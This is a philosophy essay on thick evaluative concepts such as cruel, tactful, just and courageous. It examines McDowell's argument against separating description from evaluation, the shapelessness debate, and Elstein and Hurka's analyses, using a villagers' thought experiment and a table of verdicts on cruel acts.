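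### How an outsider might succeed

Almost everyone can agree that an outsider is unlikely to master a word such as "chaste". Roberts points out that this could be so even if the word followed a value-free pattern, because the pattern might be so hard to see that sharing the insiders' evaluations is the only practical way to find it. To refute Hare, McDowell has to show that an outsider could not possibly master the word, and an outsider might try to do so in several ways.

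An outsider could begin by imitating the insiders, and Hare thought this would work. We can already say "chaste" in a certain tone of voice, or put it in quotation marks, to convey what it describes without endorsing the praise. Hare inferred that there could be a neutral concept with the same extension, which an outsider could apply by noticing how new cases resemble old ones. One reply is that only people who already understand "chaste" can use quotation marks this way. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it doesn't follow that nobody could acquire the neutral concept by another route. McDowell's reply would be that the relevant resemblances are themselves evaluative, because the cases share no non-evaluative pattern (the thesis of shapelessness). Philosophers sometimes support that thesis by saying it would explain why outsiders fail, but this cannot persuade Hare,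 who does not believe they fail.

As with Jones's sums, any finite record of cruel acts fits many different rules, which makes imitation difficult. But the village children also learn from a finite number of cases, and they succeed because they see the same resemblances as their parents. An outsider who knows what pain is, and how dogs behave when they are hurt, already shares many of these reactions. She might do well for a long time without condemning anything. She would probably misjudge cases like the infected tooth and the dog fight, which differ in whether the purpose is worth the pain, but she could correct herself after each mistake. Neither side has proved how far she could get this way. Roberts notes that McDowell did not claim to have proved shapelessness, and adds that there is no conclusive argument against it either.

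A better method might be to study the insiders' attitudes. Williams accepted that an anthropologist could learn to use a concept without adopting the values behind it, provided she could "grasp imaginatively" its evaluative point. J. E. J. Altham thought this could help Hare. If imagination is enough, someone who has learned the word this way could introduce a neutral word for the same things. Croom replies that this person still depends on the insiders' outlook, because she has to imagine it accurately and return to it whenever she meets a new case, whichever word she uses.

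Croom's reply saves the premise, because McDowell's outsider does not engage with the outlook even in imagination, but it makes the premise much less surprising. Hardly anyone is an outsider to cruelty in this sense, and people who reject the usual evaluation of *lewd* can often imagine being shocked by what shocks others.

Another critic, Olle Blomberg, asks how grasping an evaluative point in imagination differs from accepting the evaluation. Croom answers by distinguishing the point of an evaluation from its direction. A boy who learns to judge people by how they act when faced with conflict has to learn that such conduct calls for some evaluation. His upbringing will probably lead him to admire it, but he can understand how someone might despise it, and he may come to despise it himself. On this account, the descendants who admire cruelty have only reversed the direction of the evaluation,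 so they are not outsiders and should still be able to recognize new cases.

The example of the infected tooth makes this answer doubtful. To tell surgery from cruelty, the descendants need to know which purposes their ancestors thought worth the pain. They could not learn this just from knowing that hurting a dog calls for some response. They may well imagine the old standards, but to do so they need to grasp much more than Croom's distinction suggests.

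An investigator could also predict the villagers' attitudes without entering into them, as a doctor can learn what makes a patient itch without itching. The description "an act that would horrify the villagers" reports what they would feel about the act without condemning it. If the investigator knew enough about their psychology, she could use this description to predict their verdicts. But predicting their verdicts is not quite the same as mastering the concept's extension. Before the villagers learned that crabs feel pain, a perfect predictor would have correctly said that they would not call boiling live crabs cruel, even though it was cruel. She could fix this by predicting what they would say if they knew all the facts about pain.

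If the investigator succeeded, she would have a description that has the right extension but is not itself evaluative. So McDowell's premise is too strong if it denies that anyone could apply the word without sharing the outlook in imagination. But her success would not vindicate Hare, who needs a description of the acts themselves. McDowell was arguing against the idea that users of a value concept respond to a feature that is there "independently of anyone's value experience being as it is", and the investigator's description refers to that experience.

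Finally, the outsider might discover through empirical research a value-free property that all cruel acts and no others have, much as chemists discovered that water is H2O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that McDowell's argument has to exclude this possibility too. The outsider only needs to detect the property, which does not have to be part of the meaning of "cruel".

Margaret Little has said that we would struggle to state what the many ways of being cruel have in common without relying on our understanding of *cruel*. That is a reason to doubt that a value-free definition is part of the meaning of "cruel", since if it were, competent speakers should be able to state it. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that there is a value-free equivalent for research to discover, because competent speakers in 1700 could not have stated the composition of water. Context may also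 explain our failure to find definitions. How offensive a remark must be to count as rude seems to vary with context, and a word that varies in this way will resist any fixed paraphrase, whether or not it is evaluative.

The comparison with water has limits. Chemists could start from samples everyone agreed were water, and the composition they found explained why the samples behaved alike. A researcher on cruelty would have to start from people's verdicts and decide which were mistaken. The villagers' old verdict on boiling crabs is easy to discard because it rested on a false belief about pain. It is harder to say whether their grandparents were mistaken in calling neglect merely thoughtless or were using different criteria. Even a formula that fitted every verdict so far might still give the wrong verdict in a new case, like the rule that agrees with addition only for numbers below 57.

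### Writing a concept down

Suppose that the argument is sound and applies to *cruel*. The villagers fear that their horror of cruelty is fading, and they want their grandchildren to go on condemning the same acts. So they write a description of these acts without evaluative words, and an instruction to condemn whatever fits it. This will not preserve the concept, because any such description that someone without their outlook could understand will either omit some cruel acts or include some innocent ones, such as pulling out an infected tooth.

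The grandchildren could apply the document consistently and condemn sincerely, and they might agree with their grandparents about every case that had come up before. But they would have attached the old condemnation to a different concept, so a new kind of case could eventually arise in which the two generations would disagree. The grandchildren could not discover this from the document.

Reformers face the same difficulty when they want to change the criteria. Someone who wants "cruel" to cover neglect cannot just cross out "deliberately" in the old description and attach the condemnation to what is left, because what is left includes "needless". If a man leaves his dog without food for three days while he fetches a doctor for his child, he causes it pain, and the villagers have to decide whether the pain was needless. They can revise the concept only by continuing to make such judgments.

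McDowell's argument still allows people to move a value to a new description, as Stevenson described. The man who redefined "culture" as imaginative sensitivity was not trying to keep the old extension, so he did not need to be able to state it in value-free terms. The argument is a greater threat to Hare's expectation that people will keep the old description when they lose the value. If McDowell is right, people who stop condemning cruelty can keep applying the word correctly only while they can still imagine why anyone condemned it.

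All of this is compatible with Separability, as long as the condemnation in *cruel* helps determine which acts count as cruel. The villagers' document would then fail because it leaves the evaluation out of the conditions for being cruel and adds it only afterwards, as an instruction. It would be better for them to explain which purposes they think are worth an animal's pain, and why, though this would help only grandchildren who could still see the point of the explanation.

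## Whether the cases under a thick concept share a non-evaluative pattern

The villagers' attempt to write down what counts as cruel was bound to fail only if cruel acts share no non-evaluative pattern. If there is a pattern, somebody might eventually state it, and the grandchildren could follow it without feeling their grandparents' horror. McDowell thought there might be none. Simon Blackburn, replying to him in 1981, called this idea "shapelessness".

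### What shapelessness denies

Roberts defines the shape of a concept as the real similarity that unites all the things that fall under it. An evaluative concept is shapeless if no non-evaluative similarity unites those things. Pekka Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context* (2014), adds that the similarity has to be independently intelligible. He also counts possible cases as part of the extension, so a list of every cruel act in history would not give *cruel* a shape.

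The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* discusses Little's remark about the many ways of being cruel, and the examples behind it make the idea attractive. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel. A spinal tap, in which a doctor draws fluid from the patient's lower back with a needle, may hurt more than any of these but is not cruel. Little thinks we need the concept of cruelty to explain the difference. A father who beats his son to toughen him may be cruel even if the boy does become tougher, so the difference may not be just that cruel acts hurt somebody without doing him any good.

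McDowell suggests that a thick concept such as *cruel* may be shapeless, meaning that its cases share no non-evaluative pattern. This is a stronger claim than that we lack a word for the pattern. English has no word for things that weigh between three and four kilograms, but they still have their weight in common, and we could easily invent a word for them. Nor would *cruel* be shapeless just because its pattern was too complicated for anyone to put into words.

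The thesis that the cases share no non-evaluative pattern is also stronger than the claim that no such pattern is part of the word's meaning, since research might still discover one, as it did for water. G. E. Moore denied that goodness is identical to any natural property but allowed that it might always accompany one. Non-cognitivists can accept that the meaning of "cruel" does not tell us which acts are cruel. In Blackburn's view, people who apply moral words by bad standards are making a moral mistake and need not be confused about what the words mean. So McDowell's opponents are threatened only by the stronger thesis, that even a successful investigation of which acts are cruel would find no non-evaluative pattern.

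Even if cruelty is shapeless, acts can still be cruel for a reason. Nearly all the philosophers in this debate accept that the evaluative *supervenes* on the non-evaluative, which means that if two acts differ evaluatively, as when one is cruel and the other is not, they must also differ in some non-evaluative way. McDowell pointed out that this doesn't require all cruel acts to resemble each other. One could in principle describe every possible cruel act in full detail and join the descriptions with "or", but the result would be useless as a guide to cruelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that even philosophers who believe in moral principles generally agree that such a list would not be a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing.

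The non-evaluative difference may also lie outside the acts. Roberts thinks that if *tactful* is shapeless, two remarks could be exactly alike and yet only one be tactful, because their surroundings differ. She sees no way to limit in advance how much of the surroundings might matter. The same remarks would have to be tactful in two worlds only if those worlds were alike in every non-evaluative respect.

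### The argument from finite learning

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that evaluative concepts must have a shape because we manage to learn them. Their opponents are moral particularists, who deny that morality depends on general principles. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends particularism against them and reconstructs their case, which depends on four claims:

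1. We learn an evaluative word from a limited number of examples.
2. After that, we can apply it correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that we have latched on to something the cases have in common.
4. Evaluative words apply to things because of how those things are in non-evaluative respects.

They conclude that the cases must have a non-evaluative pattern in common.

The pattern need not be simple. Wittgenstein said that games have nothing in common except that they are games. Chess may resemble bridge in one way, and bridge may resemble football in another, without any feature that all three share. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all games could still have at least one feature from a certain list. This would be trivial if the list simply named the games, but a list of features can also cover a game that nobody has invented yet.

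To support the claim that evaluative words apply because of non-evaluative facts, they describe how we might judge a broken promise. We hear that a man broke a promise and think he acted wrongly. Then we learn that he had to break it to save a life, and we decide he was right. Finally we learn that many more people died because he broke it, and we return to our first verdict. Each time, new descriptive information changes our minds.

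Particularists also use such examples. In one of Kirchin's, refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it may be cruel. Refusing may be kind if her teeth are at risk, but sharing may be kinder if someone has also just hurt her feelings. Kirchin thinks such variations could continue indefinitely. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept that the same fact counts in favor of an act in one situation and against it in another. They disagree with the particularists about whether these reversals follow a pattern that a finite creature could have learned.

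Tsu's replies mostly concern the inference from our ability to learn a word to the existence of a pattern. One reply, which comes from Jay Garfield, is that if the pattern is simple enough for a child to pick up, somebody should have been able to state it by now, and if it is enormously complicated, we need to explain how children pick it up. This is a fair request for more detail but not a refutation, since children also learn grammatical rules they could not state.

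Tsu also appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one. She concluded that we learn most concepts through features of typical examples, which need not belong to every member. If so, we could learn a word without noticing anything common to all the cases. But this doesn't show that they have nothing in common, and biologists can say what penguins share with robins. It also gives McDowell little help, because if people recognized cruelty by how closely an act resembled kicking a dog, and the resemblance were non-evaluative, an outsider could learn to judge that resemblance too.

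The reply that matters most to McDowell is that we do recognize a shared pattern, but it is evaluative. Roberts says that tactful acts have an evaluative shape, because they are all tactful. Similarly, Little's three cases are alike in being cruel. This is less empty than it sounds, because children also learn from their parents how to feel about the examples, and an outsider who has only seen the examples lacks that training.

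Tsu's example is an elderly Chinese man who puts on colorful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer recognizes an act of filial piety. A foreigner might watch several performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why anyone calls them pious. He may be missing a descriptive fact rather than an evaluation. If somebody told him that the son was dancing to cheer his parents up, which is a fact about the son's intentions, he might begin to understand.

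Jackson, Pettit and Smith also object that if cruel acts shared no non-evaluative pattern, it would be incredible that we apply one word to them so consistently. They add that we expect people to justify treating similar things differently. For example, someone who opposes contraception because it is unnatural has to explain why he doesn't object to spectacles.

But a particularist can meet this demand. She has to identify a relevant difference whenever she calls one act cruel and a similar act not cruel, and she can do that one pair at a time. This does not imply that all the acts she calls cruel are alike in some single way. Tsu adds that people consistently apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. His example shows that a consistently used word can cover different kinds of thing, but not that an outsider could be unable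 to learn such a word, since anyone can learn to identify both minerals without caring about jade.

The argument from finite learning establishes that there is some regularity in how people use evaluative words, but not that we could describe the regularity in non-evaluative terms. To show that, Jackson, Pettit and Smith need more than the fact that each cruel act is cruel because of its non-evaluative features, because different features might make different acts cruel.

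### Grouping by a shared reaction

McDowell thought shapelessness was a problem for non-cognitivists, who seemed to need a value-free feature for people to react to. Blackburn replied that a shared human reaction can group things that have nothing else in common. For example, a pun, a man slipping on ice and a bishop with hiccups may have nothing in common except that people laugh at them. We can explain why people call all three funny without supposing that they have detected a special property of funniness. Similarly, the villagers may call a kick and a snub cruel because both appall them, though for different reasons.

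This also offers an answer to Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Children could learn "cruel" from a few examples because they react much as their parents do, even if the acts themselves have no common feature. One could object that a person's finite brain has to produce her horror from what she sees and hears, so there must be some pattern in what horrifies her, however complicated. That seems right, but the pattern also includes her mistakes, like the villagers' old indifference to boiling live crabs.

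Mistakes are also a problem for Blackburn. Many people wince at the thought of a spinal tap and feel nothing about a forgotten invitation, so their immediate reactions would put Little's cases into the wrong groups. Blackburn could say that the relevant reaction is the one people would have after learning the facts and considering whether the doctor was justified. But by then they are evaluating the act. A non-cognitivist can accept this, since on his view to evaluate something is to have an attitude to it. The reaction that groups cruel acts together is then no simpler than the judgment that they are cruel, and it gives an outsider no easier way to tell which acts are cruel.

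### Whether Inseparability needs shapelessness

Roberts argues that anyone who defends Inseparability must accept shapelessness. Suppose that *tactful* did have a non-evaluative shape, some set of properties to do with people's feelings that makes any act that has them good. A defender of Separability could then say that a tactful act is one that is good because it has properties of this general kind, without saying which properties they are. An outsider would find it very hard to identify them, but they would exist. Roberts thinks the defender of Inseparability has to deny that there is such a set of properties in order to rule out this analysis.

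It is fairly plausible that tactful acts share no non-evaluative pattern. Someone may be tactful by slipping out of a conversation unnoticed, but also by staying and drawing attention to herself. Interrupting a speaker is usually impolite, yet it can be tactful if it saves him from a blunder. Roberts holds that we have to judge each case by its own details, because no rule specifies in advance which features will make an act tactful.

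The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees with Roberts about the requirement, since it considers Inseparability strictly compatible with descriptive equivalents. There is no conflict if Inseparability concerns only how we think about tact, since the concept *tactful* might be undivided even if some long description happened to pick out the same acts. If Inseparability is also a claim about what it *is* for an act to be tactful, as Roberts takes it to be, such a description is more awkward, because being tactful might then seem to be nothing more than fitting it. Moore's view of goodness shows that one can resist that suggestion, so Roberts's requirement is not quite inescapable.

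Roberts shows that shapelessness is not enough for Inseparability. Blackburn's sneering use of "fat" is also shapeless, although it has two separate components. She concludes that a defender of Inseparability must add that calling an act tactful is itself an evaluation, not a way of calling it good.

### Pain and other hard cases

Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness has anything special to do with values. *Painful* seems to be a descriptive concept. Yet if we had to say what all painful experiences in people, dogs and crabs have in common, without relying on the concept of pain, we might do no better than we did with cruelty.

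He finds a similar difficulty in biology. Biologists classify parts of an organism by their structure and their role in its development. Knocking out a gene may have no effect on a structure, because other genes have the same function. Removing a few cells, however, may seriously disrupt the structure's development. So the biologists' classification of structures may not match any pattern in the genes or cells.

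If Väyrynen is right, Little's examples show at most that we can't capture cruelty without using the concept *cruel*. To conclude that cruel acts share no non-evaluative pattern, we would already have to know that *cruel* is an evaluative concept. If it weren't, being cruel would itself be the non-evaluative pattern that these acts share.

The biological example is enough to show that the difficulty can arise without values. One might object to the pain example, though not to the biological one, that calling something painful already means saying there is something bad about it. Roberts assumes that defenders of Inseparability will count even *suffering* as evaluative.

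Väyrynen also uses the comparison with pain to question why shapelessness in ethics should refute non-cognitivism, or the view that values are part of the natural world. The bodily states involved in pain may have nothing physical in common across species. Mental states could still depend entirely on physical ones, and hardly anyone would take the lack of a common physical pattern as proof that they do not.

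Some concepts may also look shapeless only because we compare cases from different contexts. An old redwood and an old bumblebee are very different ages, but when we are discussing only bumblebees, all the old ones have lived longer than a certain time. Väyrynen thinks *selfish* could work like this. In a given conversation, there might be a standard for how strongly a person must prefer her own happiness to the greater happiness of others to count as selfish. Everyone who exceeds that standard then has something non-evaluative in common, and an outsider who knew the standard could pick them out.

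This is harder to apply to *cruel*. The corresponding standard would set how much good an act must do, and for whom, to justify the pain it causes. Sometimes a conversation settles this well enough. But when people disagree about whether an act is cruel, they often disagree about the standard itself, and then they have to evaluate before an outsider has anything to follow.

### An eleventh case

Suppose the villagers, who now condemn neglect as well as deliberate torment, have judged ten acts. A newcomer wants to find a descriptive rule that fits all ten verdicts.

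| Act | Does it hurt anyone? | Whom does it spare greater pain? | Villagers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking a dog | Yes | Nobody | Cruel |
| Teasing a sensitive person | Yes | Nobody | Cruel |
| Forgetting to invite a friend to a party | Yes | Nobody | Cruel |
| Boiling a live crab | Yes | Nobody | Cruel |
| Making a dog fight for a bet | Yes | Nobody | Cruel |
| Forgetting to feed a dog for three days | Yes | Nobody | Cruel |
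| Giving a patient a spinal tap | Yes | The patient | Not cruel |
| Pulling out a dog's infected tooth | Yes | The same dog | Not cruel |
| Setting a child's broken arm | Yes | The same child | Not cruel |
| Brushing a dog | No | Nobody | Not cruel |
| Drawing blood from a healthy dog, painfully, to treat five sick dogs | Yes | The five sick dogs | None yet |

The newcomer thinks of two rules. Under the *same-creature rule*, an act is cruel if it hurts a creature without sparing that creature greater pain. Under the *any-creature rule*, an act is cruel if it hurts a creature without sparing any creature greater pain. Both rules classify the first ten acts correctly, because whenever one of those acts prevented greater pain, it did so for the creature it hurt. The rules differ on the eleventh act. Drawing the blood is cruel under the same-creature rule, because the healthy dog gains nothing,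 but not under the any-creature rule.

The conflict between the rules is not evidence for shapelessness, because one of them or a third rule might be correct. Rules for *painful* could conflict in the same way. If ten experiences were all either long and intense or brief and mild, a rule about intensity and a rule about duration would fit them equally well, but would classify a mild ache that lasts all day differently.

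Jackson, Pettit and Smith would say that ten cases are too few. On their view, a pattern in the villagers' competent use of "cruel" settles the eleventh case, and the newcomer should look for that pattern by asking about many more cases. He might ask about a father who beats his son and really does spare him greater pain later. If the villagers call this cruel, both rules are wrong. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also allow that a competent speaker may find some cases indeterminate, and the blood-drawing may be one of them.

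A particularist would tell the newcomer to stop looking for a rule and consider the details of the dog's case. It may matter whether the man could have dulled the pain, and whether he had promised someone to look after this dog. If these details show that the act is cruel, they settle this case, but they might count differently in a twelfth case. Blackburn would add that if anything groups this act with the others, it is how people feel about it once they know the details. If they still disagree, they can only go on arguing about whether such an act is acceptable.

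How far a record of past verdicts can guide people in unfamiliar cases depends on which of these views is right. If there is a pattern, a longer record will eliminate more of the wrong rules, though never all of them. If there is none, every descriptive rule of manageable length will eventually go wrong, however long the record. In either case, it would help the newcomer to learn the villagers' reasons as well as their verdicts. If they say that pulling out the tooth was not cruel because it was good for the dog, they favor the same-creature rule. If they say it was not cruel because it prevented more pain than it caused, they favor the other rule. A particularist would still treat these reasons as a guide to what may matter next time, not as a rule.

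Whether there is a pattern also affects what counts as a revision. Suppose the villagers' use of *cruel* has followed the any-creature rule, but they now decide that drawing the blood is cruel. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would have to say that the villagers have either made a mistake or changed their criteria. A particularist could say that they have judged a new case correctly by the criteria they always had, even though no rule drawn from their earlier verdicts would have predicted this one. So if *cruel* is shapeless, a surprising verdict is much weaker evidence that people have changed the concept.

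## Analyses in which evaluation helps decide what the concept covers

A concept can have separable parts even if no value-free description in its meaning covers the same cases, as Blackburn's sneering "fat" showed. The phrase "worthwhile book" is a simpler example, since anyone can tell books from other objects without knowing which books are worthwhile.

*Pig-headed* seems to work this way too. On Blackburn's account, which Kirchin quotes, a pig-headed person is harder to persuade than he ought to be, and people who admire a stubborn man's resolution will deny that he is pig-headed.

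Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, argue that evaluation helps decide what many thick concepts cover. They accept McDowell's premise about outsiders and agree that it refutes Hare's and Stevenson's analyses. Those analyses may suit a slur for Germans, since anyone can find out who is German. But Elstein and Hurka think McDowell refuted only the simplest form of Separability.

Dancy had already objected to this approach. He said that any amount of descriptive meaning could be the whole meaning of some word, so the descriptive part of a thick concept should be able to stand alone as a neutral concept. Elstein and Hurka can agree that it does. *Book* is a neutral concept, but it does not have the same extension as *worthwhile book*. They think Dancy assumes that if the description helps fix the extension, it must fix it alone.

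### Justice with the good-making properties left open

Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "distributively just" does not say which properties make a distribution good. It says that something is distributively just when it meets three conditions:

- It is good.
- It has certain properties, which the analysis does not name, that distributions have as distributions. How the shares compare in size is one example.
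- Those properties make any distribution that has them good.

Suppose one person thinks a just distribution gives everyone the same amount of happiness, and another thinks it gives more to those who deserve more. If "just" meant "equal, and good for being equal" to the first and "proportional to merit, and good for that" to the second, they would have different concepts. They could still disagree about what makes distributions good, but they also seem to disagree about whether a single concept, justice, applies to a particular distribution. The analysis allows this second disagreement because it treats them as sharing the concept and having different beliefs about the properties it leaves unnamed.

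The analysis still rules out some uses. Helping a stranger may be admirable, but it is not distributively just, because it isn't a distribution. According to Elstein and Hurka, someone also misuses the word if they call a distribution "just" on the grounds that generous people brought it about. A utilitarian's claim that a just distribution is whichever one produces the most happiness is harder to classify. It is a theory of justice if a distribution's effects count among its relevant properties, and otherwise it is a proposal to do without justice. Elstein and Hurka doubt that there is a settled answer to which it is.

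They also distinguish what a speaker would call just, which depends on the properties she *believes* make distributions good, from what is just, which depends on the properties that really do. So an outsider needs to know a community's evaluations to predict how its members will use the word, and needs correct evaluations to know whether they are using it rightly.

The analysis contains no descriptive equivalent of "just", but it may imply that one exists. If equality turned out to be what makes distributions good in the relevant way, "equal" would be a value-free description that applied to all just distributions and no others. Elstein and Hurka seem to accept this consequence, since they hold that some property always fully determines what a thick concept covers, even though the meaning of the word doesn't specify that property. Their analysis therefore explains why knowing the meaning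 of "just" is not enough to identify just distributions. It doesn't support McDowell's view that research could never discover a value-free pattern in them.

They have a partial answer. If no general principle captures which things are good, none will capture which things are just, because goodness is a component of justice. *Just* would then be shapeless and still have separable parts. But if so, they could hardly keep the condition that the unnamed properties make *any* distribution that has them good.

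### Particular instances and warranted feelings

Stephan Burton had proposed an analysis without that condition in 1992. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a selfish act is bad in a certain way in virtue of some particular instance of putting oneself before others. Other instances need not be bad. Taking a benefit might not be selfish if it could have gone to two other people who would each have gained as much as you did, but it might be if there were seven of them. The meaning of "selfish" doesn't determine which further details matter. Elstein and Hurka report that Burton also denied that any narrower property could pick out exactly the bad instances, even in principle. His view therefore suits someone who thinks selfish acts share no value-free pattern.

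It is less clear that Burton has analyzed *selfish* in simpler terms. If a man keeps his coat while a friend shivers, putting himself first may be bad because it is unkind or because it breaks a promise. To tell whether it is bad in the way that makes an act selfish, we may already need to know what selfishness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about whether we can pick out the relevant details without relying on our understanding of the thick concept. If we can't, the analysis is circular, though *selfish* might still have parts.

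Gibbard, also writing in 1992, explained *lewd* through a special kind of shock and censure, "L-censoriousness", that he supposed goes with finding something lewd. To call a display lewd is to say that it warrants this feeling toward the person responsible, because it passes certain limits on sexual display and passing those limits generally warrants the feeling. Any further grounds for the feeling must concern sexual displays as such, so someone who objects to a striptease only because it blocks traffic does not find it lewd. The analysis leaves the limits open, so people shocked by bare ankles can share the concept with people shocked only by nudity.

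Elstein and Hurka consider Gibbard's analysis essentially their own, with a specific feeling in place of the thin concept *wrong*, and Kirchin agrees. As a non-cognitivist, Gibbard thought that calling a feeling warranted expresses acceptance of norms for feeling and does not state a truth. Elstein and Hurka intend their analyses to suit cognitivists as well as non-cognitivists.

Whether a concept's value is analyzed in terms of a feeling or a thin concept affects what it takes to keep that value. Suppose nudity no longer shocks the people on a beach, but they still think it mildly wrong. The value of *lewd* has survived if the concept requires only wrongness, but if it requires that shock be warranted, they should say the nudity is not lewd.

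The choice of analysis also affects how a critic can object. In Gibbard's invented example, the Kumi apply the word "gopa" to the dangerous killing of outsiders. If their concept is a complete description with praise added, a visitor appalled by these killings must admit that they are gopa and can only refuse to join in the praise. But if *gopa* entails *good*, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes for the sake of argument, she can deny that the killings are gopa, because they are not good. Williams would have rejected the supposition. He thought the members of a traditional and unreflective society might have no concept as general as *good*, in which case their thick concepts could not entail it.

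If Elstein and Hurka are right about such words, people who reject the value of a thick concept altogether should conclude that nothing falls under it. Someone who thinks no sexual display is wrong as such would have to say that nothing has ever been lewd. Some people would accept that, but others avoid the word.

### Courage and the good it serves

Elstein and Hurka don't think that leaving some properties open is enough to analyze the virtues. Their main example is courage. The Spartans who held the pass of Thermopylae against the Persian army were courageous, whereas a man who lets a robber kill him to save a nickel is foolhardy. Both accept death, but Greek civilization was worth dying for and a nickel is not. So the description of a courageous act must itself contain an evaluation:

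- The act is good.
- The agent accepts harm, or a risk of harm, for the sake of goods greater than the evil of that harm.
- This property makes any act that has it good.

The global evaluation, that the act itself is good, applies to everything that falls under *courageous*. The comparison between the goods and the harm is an embedded evaluation. It concerns what the agent was trying to achieve, so people can make it without any view about who is courageous. It also matters outside discussions of courage, since if Greek civilization was worth dying for, it was worth supporting in peacetime too. McDowell wrote only about evaluations of the acts that fall under a concept, and Elstein and Hurka think he overlooked how embedded evaluations can also affect what the concept covers.

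Embedded evaluations also help to analyze cruelty. Hilary Putnam doubted that anyone could analyze *cruel* as causing deep suffering and being bad for that reason. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anesthetics, yet they were not normally cruel, and someone who corrupts a young person to stop her from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka reply that cruelty involves causing some *evil* from a desire for it or indifference to it. The surgeons neither wanted the pain nor were indifferent to it. The loss of a great talent is an evil, or at least the loss of a great good, so the corrupter is cruel.

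This would change the verdict in the villagers' case. Their ancestors, who boiled crabs alive before anyone suspected that it hurt, were arguably not indifferent to the crabs' pain, because they didn't know about it. The discovery that it hurts would then show that it is cruel to carry on unmoved, but not that the ancestors had been cruel. If cruelty instead depends on what one does to the animal, whatever one's motives, the ancestors were cruel without knowing it.

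Brent Kyle's Expansion View also puts an evaluation inside the concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kyle thinks a thick concept is an expanded thin one, much as "ready" can express *ready to party* in one conversation and *ready for work* in another. *Kind* might be *good* expanded to *good to someone as an end*, and *courageous* might be *true* expanded to *true to a good cause despite risk*. The thin concept is a distinct part of the thick one, but the thick concept need not have a value-free part with the same extension.

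Kyle's formula also fits many reckless acts, since they too are true to a good cause despite risk. He offers it only as a rough illustration, so he can add to it. But if we can explain recklessness only by contrasting it with courage, adding that the act must not be reckless would make the analysis circular.

Elstein and Hurka's comparison of goods and harms looks like a suitable addition, although in its simple form it also admits some reckless acts. A swimmer might try to save ten people clinging to a wreck in a storm, although she has only a one in a hundred chance of succeeding and will almost certainly drown. She accepts harm for the sake of a greater good, since ten lives outweigh one. But if we take the chances into account, she gives up nearly one life for an expected gain of a tenth of a life.

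Elstein and Hurka can exclude this case, because they also say more generally that accepting harm is courageous when the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it. Her poor chance of success weakens the reasons for going. We can see this without already knowing whether she is courageous, so the improved analysis isn't circular. It may still leave room for dispute, because not all reasons concern results. If someone sacrifices her career for a protest against her company that will achieve nothing further, people who value symbolic acts for their own sake may call her courageous, and others will call her foolhardy.

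### A change of mind about justice

Suppose Maria agrees with Robert Nozick that a distribution is just when people are entitled to what they have, for example through voluntary exchange. In her town, people have freely paid a boatbuilder so much that he owns most of the harbor, while the widows of drowned sailors live in poverty. Maria calls this just and thinks taxing the boatbuilder to support the widows would be unjust. Then she reads John Rawls, who held among other things that economic inequalities must benefit the worst off. She now calls the old distribution unjust and the taxed one just.

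On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, Maria has the same concept of justice as before, and it is just as positive, though she may seem to have adopted new criteria. The criteria never included entitlement or the position of the worst off, only whatever properties make distributions good, and she has changed her mind about which properties those are. Her revision is therefore a correction, or at least an attempted one. It changes what she counts as just but not what is just, since that always depended on which properties really do make distributions good.

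Her case also avoids the difficulty about Stevenson's "culture", where the praise might have stuck to any new description that someone gave the word. Maria applies the word "just" to the taxed distribution because she has come to think that helping the worst off makes a distribution good. The word therefore still expresses praise under its new description, and her admiration for the distribution doesn't depend on its being called "just".

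### A change of mind about a cause

The evaluation embedded in *courageous* allows a different revision, in which a change in values changes who counts as courageous. A town might have a statue of a soldier who died defending a bridge to keep an enemy flag from flying over it and insulting the king. The townspeople used to think the king's honor was worth dying for, and they now think it is worth nothing. They have learned no new facts about the soldier, who knew the danger and mastered his fear. But if courage requires accepting harm for the sake of a greater good, they should conclude that he was foolhardy. They still admire courage as much as before, and its criteria are the same, but they no longer think he met them.

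They will probably have to revise other judgments too. If the soldier had turned down a bribe to leave the bridge, they might once have called this integrity. Now they have less reason to, because integrity, in Elstein and Hurka's view, also requires a good goal. A man who keeps working on his beer-mat collection while the Nazis rise to power does not have integrity, however faithful he is to his project.

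Elstein and Hurka use such connections against the view that we must judge which acts are courageous before we can discover which goals are good in the sense relevant to courage, and similarly for integrity. If that were so, someone could know that a goal was worth dying for and still wonder whether it was worth sticking to when offered money to abandon it. They allow that a judgment about courage can be *evidence* about a goal. The townspeople's grandparents may have inferred from the soldier's courage that the king's honor must matter. But in their view the worth of the goal explains why an act is courageous, not the other way around.

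Many people will still want to call the soldier courageous. Elstein and Hurka allow for this, because they think the ordinary concept does not settle whether the goal must actually be good. It may be enough that the agent blamelessly believes it is. A soldier brought up to revere the king could then still count as courageous. This proposal does not cover a soldier who ought to have known that his cause was evil, yet even his enemies may say that he fought courageously. A defender of the analysis could reply that they admire his mastery of fear and not what he did with it. That is possible, but it is not obvious that speakers have this distinction in mind.

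### Descriptions that cannot inherit the value

The analyses allow only some revisions, because each analysis names a general type of thing or property that stays fixed. Maria can go from entitlement to the condition of the worst off, since both are candidates for what makes a distribution good. She can't extend the concept's praise to kindness to strangers by calling it distributively just, because an act of kindness is not a distribution. Elstein and Hurka also think it would be a misuse to call it unjust that some people have hairier forearms than others, because justice concerns the distribution of things that have some value, and forearm hair has none.

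This analysis helps explain a difference that Hare's test of firmness does not. The praise in "courage" can extend to standing up to public opinion because that belongs to the type the analysis specifies, whereas lying in the sun is the wrong type of thing to be industrious. If *industrious* also has a fixed type, people who started using the word to praise sunbathers would be expressing a different concept with it.

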